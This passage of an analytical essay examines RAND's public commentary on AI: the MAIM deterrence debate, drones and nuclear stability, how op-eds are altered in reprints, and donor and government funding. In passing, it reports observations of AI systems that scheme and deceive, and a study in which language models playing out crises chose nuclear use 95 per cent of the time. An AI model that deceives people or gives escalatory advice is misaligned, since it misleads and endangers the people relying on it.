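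The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. About a week later, RAND published a reply by three of its political scientists and strategists, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They thought the nuclear comparison was wrong in several respects.

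They doubted that the threat was credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. No event as unmistakable as a missile launch marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point likewise finds Cold War thinking useful but lists the difficulty of observing thresholds as one limit of the nuclear analogy.

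Their most interesting objection is about incentives. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so the prospect of losing the project gives it no reason to stop. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and sabotage would succeed nine times out of ten. Stopping is worth nothing, while racing is worth 10 on average, so racing is the better choice unless sabotage also does additional damage of more than about 11. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this problem, because the punishment is the destruction of the country.

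Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the RAND authors and other critics six months later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that most of the dangers come from the race itself, because states would spy on each other, misjudge each other and consider attacking even if no one had proposed MAIM. In their view, MAIM would at least add agreed warnings, inspections and gradually escalating responses. They also rejected the charge that sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", because they saw it as self-defence against the aggression of a bid for total dominance.

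They would threaten sabotage mainly over "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research on their successors. They pointed out that deterrence often works without a precise threshold, as with cyberattacks on the American power grid.

This focus on recursion partly answers the objection about incentives. A state that gave up only recursion could keep the rest of its AI programme, which might be worth much more than a one-in-ten chance of superintelligence. But that works only if outsiders can tell whether a lab has moved from using AI heavily in research to doing research with no people. Inspectors might be able to tell, but spies probably couldn't do so reliably, so the proposal depends on inspections that countries have not agreed to.

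The two sides also disagree about how many targets there are. The RAND authors count hundreds. Hendrycks and Khoja point to enormous data centres that are difficult to bury, weak security at the labs, and fragile chip supply chains. Both could be right, because stopping one training run takes far less than stopping a country's AI industry. But a state that lost only one run could start again, so the smaller attack would cause a shorter delay.

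Michael Mazarr returned to the subject in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War superpowers avoided war because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja had already accepted that MAIM is pre-emptive, and compared it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but they don't think it has to resemble nuclear deterrence to work.

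Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He combines this with better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and above all resilience, such as dispersed data centres and stronger cybersecurity, and calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium". He ends by quoting at length a summary of the idea that he asked ChatGPT to write, adding "Nicely said". This is an unusual way to finish a strategy paper, and the summary adds no evidence.

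Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven steps, so no country will suddenly have to choose between attacking and surrendering. If he is right, MAIM solves a problem that won't arise. But if recursion turned a small lead into a huge one within months, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep when it was most needed. Mazarr acknowledges that a single profound threshold would change his assessment.

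Resilience looks worthwhile in both cases. Karl Mueller, another of the three critics, reached a similar view in an Expert Insights paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). It advises the United States to focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, however the technology develops, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down.

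### Drones, nuclear weapons and crises

RAND researchers have also written about how AI and related technologies could change how wars are fought. A January 2026 RAND research report divides the subject into four competitions: quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralised versus decentralised command, and cyber offence versus cyber defence.

Raphael Cohen's 2025 commentary on strategic bombing also concerns quantity. According to the summary in RAND's newsletter, Cohen argues that precise long-range drones and missiles let governments and armed groups bombard distant targets relatively cheaply, as in Ukraine, the Middle East and Ethiopia. He thinks strategic bombing appeals to them because of an old belief that air power is precise and can end wars quickly, but that the results fall short of this belief.

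The history of bombing gives his argument a good deal of support. But cheap drones may be worth launching just to use up expensive air defences, even if the attacker doesn't expect a quick victory. In that case, disappointing results won't discourage anyone. The argument is also about cheap, accurate weapons in general, and would need more evidence to show what happens when AI chooses the targets or coordinates the swarm.

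A country deters an attack by keeping some of its nuclear missiles where the enemy can't find them. In a feature about a RAND paper, republished as part of the World Economic Forum's *Resilience, Peace and Security* (2018), Edward Geist warned that AI could undermine this deterrence without controlling any weapons. A surveillance system that seemed able to see everything might convince a country that it could lose its missiles in a first strike. Its leaders might then think they would lose if they hesitated, which "could give them itchier trigger fingers".

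The feature is old and is not a commentary, but its reasoning has aged well because it depends on what leaders believe about the system, even if the system doesn't work. The effect could reverse if AI also made missiles easier to hide, such as by generating convincing decoys. Whether AI makes nuclear war more likely depends on whether it helps more with finding missiles or hiding them, and on whether leaders notice.

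Geist's scenario is more plausible than Vermeer's, in which an AI launches the missiles itself. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) criticizes researchers and policymakers for fixating on that possibility and neglecting more realistic threats. It describes a King's College London study in which language models playing out international crises used nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. Such a simulation is little evidence of whether a government would give an AI its launch codes, but it is more worrying as a sign of the advice a model might give a frightened leader with ten minutes to decide.

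In their Foreign Affairs essay, Chorev and Predd focus less on any particular weapon than on the government's need to plan for an AI crisis before one arrives. They argue that national security leaders rarely get to choose their crises. The attacks of September 11 overturned George W. Bush's plans to reduce American commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hopes for a stable relationship with Moscow.

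The examples show that surprises are common, but not which one to prepare for. A government that assumes the worst about AI has less time and money for the next pandemic or invasion. But planning costs little compared with most defence spending, so this objection applies mainly to the expensive measures a plan might recommend.

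## How the pieces reach the press, and how independent they are

Chorev and Predd's essay appeared in Foreign Affairs before RAND listed it on its website. Other pieces are first published on rand.org and spread when another site reprints them or a journalist writes about them. RAND also promotes both kinds.

A piece's label is a poor guide to where it came from. Nelson Lim, a social scientist at RAND, wrote *Your new teammate is a machine. Are you ready?* (2025) for Fortune, which labelled it "Commentary", the same word RAND uses for its own series.

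RAND's main channel is Policy Currents, an email newsletter "for policy people". RAND led the issue of 12 March 2024 with the panel on existential risk, a day after posting the write-up. The issue of 4 December 2025, *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, opened with a study that treats the AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China must each choose between speeding up and cooperating. Further down, RAND recommended a New York Times piece by one of its researchers on negotiations between Russia and Ukraine. Subscribers get research and opinion in the same email. It ends with links to RAND's accounts on LinkedIn, X, Instagram and Facebook.

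The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has a newsletter on Substack. Mitre and Predd introduced the project there under their own names in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. But on the centre's website, RAND lists recent posts as "by RAND", without naming a researcher. A reporter who credits one of these posts to RAND as a whole is therefore following RAND's own attribution.

### One op-ed in several versions

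Vermeer's op-ed on extinction shows how much a piece can change as it travels. All the dates are from 2025.

| Date | Where it appeared | What readers got |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Scientific American's website | The original text, labelled "Opinion" |
| By early June | Probably rand.org | A repost |
| 4 June | ConsumerAffairs | A news story with reworded quotations |
| July | A copy labelled "Common Dreams" | The original text |
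| September | Scientific American's print magazine | An edited text, which is now also the online version |

The evidence that RAND reposted the piece is indirect. In June the Existential Risk Observatory called it a "blog post" that accompanied RAND's report, and ConsumerAffairs described it as "originally published by Scientific American", a phrase people usually use when they have found something elsewhere.

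Common Dreams, a progressive news site, may never have run the op-ed. The July copy credits the site and describes the story as "unaltered", but it links to Scientific American and still has that magazine's appeal for subscribers in the middle of the text. An automated news feed probably attached the wrong name.

The copy is still useful because it preserves wording that the magazine later cut. In it, Vermeer follows the famous statement on extinction risk with "Okay, guys" and describes himself as sceptical when he proposed the project. The September text omits both remarks, which makes him sound more neutral, although it keeps a reference to his team's "AI skepticism."

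Other edits affect the argument. The second version omits a warning that people might intentionally create an AI with all four of the capabilities needed for extinction. Where Vermeer rejects a halt to AI development, he first called extinction a "plausible" outcome and now calls it a "possible" one. This makes his conclusion easier to accept, because a plausible catastrophe is a stronger reason to stop. Both versions give the wrong date for the statement on extinction risk.

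ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* changed more. It puts quotation marks around several sentences that appear in neither version of the op-ed. Some could come from an interview, but the story doesn't mention one, and it says Vermeer "wrote" two of them. Most are fair paraphrases, but one goes further than he did by quoting him as saying that the four capabilities "are being developed, even if unintentionally." Vermeer had written that developers were already trying to build more autonomous AI and had observed AI that could scheme and deceive. He called an AI with all four capabilities plausible, but didn't say that all four were in development.

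The list of main points at the top of the story is also misleading. It describes climate change as an unlikely route to extinction but leaves out the exception Vermeer made for the strongest greenhouse gases. The story mentions these gases further down.

### What happened to the interviews

RAND's newsletter about the 2024 panel gave only each expert's biggest worry. The Debrief's story also reported how they answered the question in the title. Boudreaux and Alstott thought AI did threaten humanity's future, Welburn and Kalra did not see it as an irreversible threat at present, and Geist was unsure.

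But The Debrief added two academics who had nothing to do with the event. One of them, Roman Yampolskiy, gives the story its most alarming line, that humanity faces "an almost guaranteed event" that could cause an existential catastrophe. He appears directly after the five panellists, and readers learn only several paragraphs later that he wasn't on the panel, so a hasty reader could easily attribute his view to RAND.

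TRANSCEND Media Service reprinted Boudreaux's 2026 interview almost word for word on 13 July, about a month after RAND published it, as *Will We Know if Artificial Intelligence Takes Over?* (2026). The site spelled out "AI" in the title, credited the text to Irving (2026), and added a notice that copyright owners have not always authorised its use of their material, which it considers fair use.

The reprint's link back to rand.org contains tracking codes from an email campaign, so someone at the site probably found the interview through a RAND email. A reprint like this partly reflects how many people RAND emails.

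### Reports and testimony

Much of the press coverage of RAND's AI work draws on work other than its commentary. The Washington Times (2025) reported in March that "The Rand Corporation is warning lawmakers" about sudden AI "wonder weapons". The warning came from Jim Mitre's written testimony to a Senate committee. He described an AI so good at finding flaws in computer systems that a country could use it to disable an enemy's ability to strike back. Mitre wrote that AGI "might" make this possible, but the newspaper's opening sentence omitted that qualification.

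Owens, who covered the August 2026 biosecurity report for Axios, credited its recommendations to RAND but also named Guerra as lead author and interviewed her. Crediting RAND is more reasonable here than for Guerra's op-ed, because RAND reviews its research reports. Blogs are less careful about such differences. ArnoldIT's *A Job Bright Spot* (2025), for example, refers to a feature on AI and employment simply as "Rand's article".

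### Does attention mean influence?

A reprint or a news story shows that an editor thought a piece would interest readers, but not that anyone in government read it, let alone that it changed a decision.

Even testimony is hard to connect to what politicians do next. Mitre's testimony at the hearing might explain Senator Mike Rounds's call for the Pentagon to work with private AI developers. But The Washington Times reports that Rounds had just come from a closed meeting with Cyber Command and two Pentagon technology offices, which could explain his view equally well.

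The best-documented case of RAND influencing AI policy is its direct help to the White House on an executive order on AI, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order's fourth section required developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), later wrote to Matheny demanding a detailed account of RAND's role. His letter cites a December 2023 Politico article, which reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the fourth section.

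Cruz also pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee about six weeks earlier. This is weaker evidence than the drafts, since other people may have been asking for the same things.

According to the letter, Matheny acknowledged that RAND had helped days before Biden signed the order, and a spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*, RAND said that Matheny himself had no role and that its researchers had offered technical expertise. None of this really contradicts Politico, because initial recommendations can be long and detailed. The two sides mostly disagree about how much the help mattered.

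RAND's commentary plays a small part in this story. Cruz's letter cites the 2024 panel interview in a footnote about the drafts, so at least one piece of it reached a senator's office, where staff used it against RAND.

### Gifts for work on AI

Governments often ask research organisations for technical help, but the order became controversial partly because Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on the dangers of advanced AI, was funding RAND's work on AI. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October. A gift of $2.5 million followed in 2024. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records $6 million that August, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records $2.5 million in May 2025. The five gifts total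 $27 million in just over two years.

Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend the $6 million, and he allocated it to the Technology and Security Policy Center, which employs many of RAND's AI authors. This gave the foundation less control over individual projects, but it had chosen Matheny knowing his views. When it explained its first gift, it praised his earlier work on technology and security.

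The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes a possible conflict of interest. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was a major early investor in the AI company Anthropic. In 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving the same year.

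Cruz's letter overstates these connections. It calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", although a wealthy couple funded it. It also cites a year-old announcement to describe Matheny as a member of the trust that oversees Anthropic, but he had left the trust in December 2023.

The debate over chip export controls is a good test of whether the money influences the commentaries. In early 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the controls, and Heim's commentaries defended them at about the same time. A critic could read the commentaries as serving the donor's interests, but people who worry about advanced AI often support the controls anyway, and as the Washington Examiner itself points out, donors often choose people who already agree with them.

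Vermeer's op-ed is harder to explain by either account. His doubts about extinction are awkward for Moskovitz as a donor who wanted people to take AI risk seriously, but his opposition to a halt suits Moskovitz as an investor in an AI company. When a donor has interests on both sides, a critic can find a motive for almost any conclusion, so the motive does little to show whether the conclusion is right.

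The gifts probably affect which questions RAND studies more than what it says about them. A foundation that pays for research on the dangers of AI will get more of it, even if it never asks for edits.

### Government money

Government contracts are a much larger source of income. RAND's *How We're Funded* puts revenue at $469.7 million for the 2025 financial year, after deducting subcontracts and research that RAND initiated itself. About 71 per cent came from federal agencies. The Army, the Air Force, the Secretary of War's office and other national security agencies provided about 39 per cent of the total. Contributions and foundations together made up 19 per cent, and the private sector less than 1 per cent. The companies that commissioned at least $100,000 of work include Microsoft's Dutch branch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

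This matters most for the commentary on China and military AI, since the Pentagon has a large interest in both. RAND's researchers do criticise the government in public, as Lin and Heim did when they described the Commerce Department's mistakes over chips. But they were asking Washington to carry out its own policy better, which is safer than arguing that the policy is wrong.

RAND's *Philanthropically Supported Research* addresses concerns about donors by saying that findings and recommendations are based on data and evidence, and so do not necessarily reflect what clients or donors want. RAND also screens projects for conflicts of interest and requires disclosure. These precautions are reasonable for research but less reassuring for an op-ed, whose recommendations rest on the author's own judgment.

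### What readers learn about funding

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), a longer publication in its Expert Insights series, includes a funding disclosure. RAND states that it started the work independently and paid for it with operating income and philanthropic gifts. It gives the address of a list of donors but doesn't identify which donor paid for the paper.

Commentary readers get less information about funding. The text of the Boudreaux and Marcellino interviews doesn't identify who funded the work they discuss. Scientific American identified Vermeer as a RAND scientist and added that his views were not necessarily the magazine's, but it didn't mention who had paid for his research. Readers who want to know have to find the underlying report. Boudreaux's interview links to his, and the reprint includes the link.

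### A withdrawn report

In October 2025 RAND published a research report on how the United States and China could make their rivalry less dangerous. RAND promoted it in Policy Currents and summarised proposals such as a declaration that each country accepts the other's nuclear deterrent. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that RAND withdrew the report within a couple of days.

RAND withdrew *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025) and explains on the report's page only that the document "has been withdrawn for further review." RAND also states there that every research report undergoes rigorous peer review, so either the reviewers missed something or someone objected after publication.

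Nothing RAND has published indicates whether it took the report down because of political pressure or a serious factual error. The report recommended accommodation with China and RAND depends heavily on military clients, which is some reason to suspect pressure, but RAND would probably have posted the same notice if it had found such an error. The Japan Times (2025) was discussing the report's argument on 6 November. If The Wire's timing is right, that was weeks after RAND had taken the report down.
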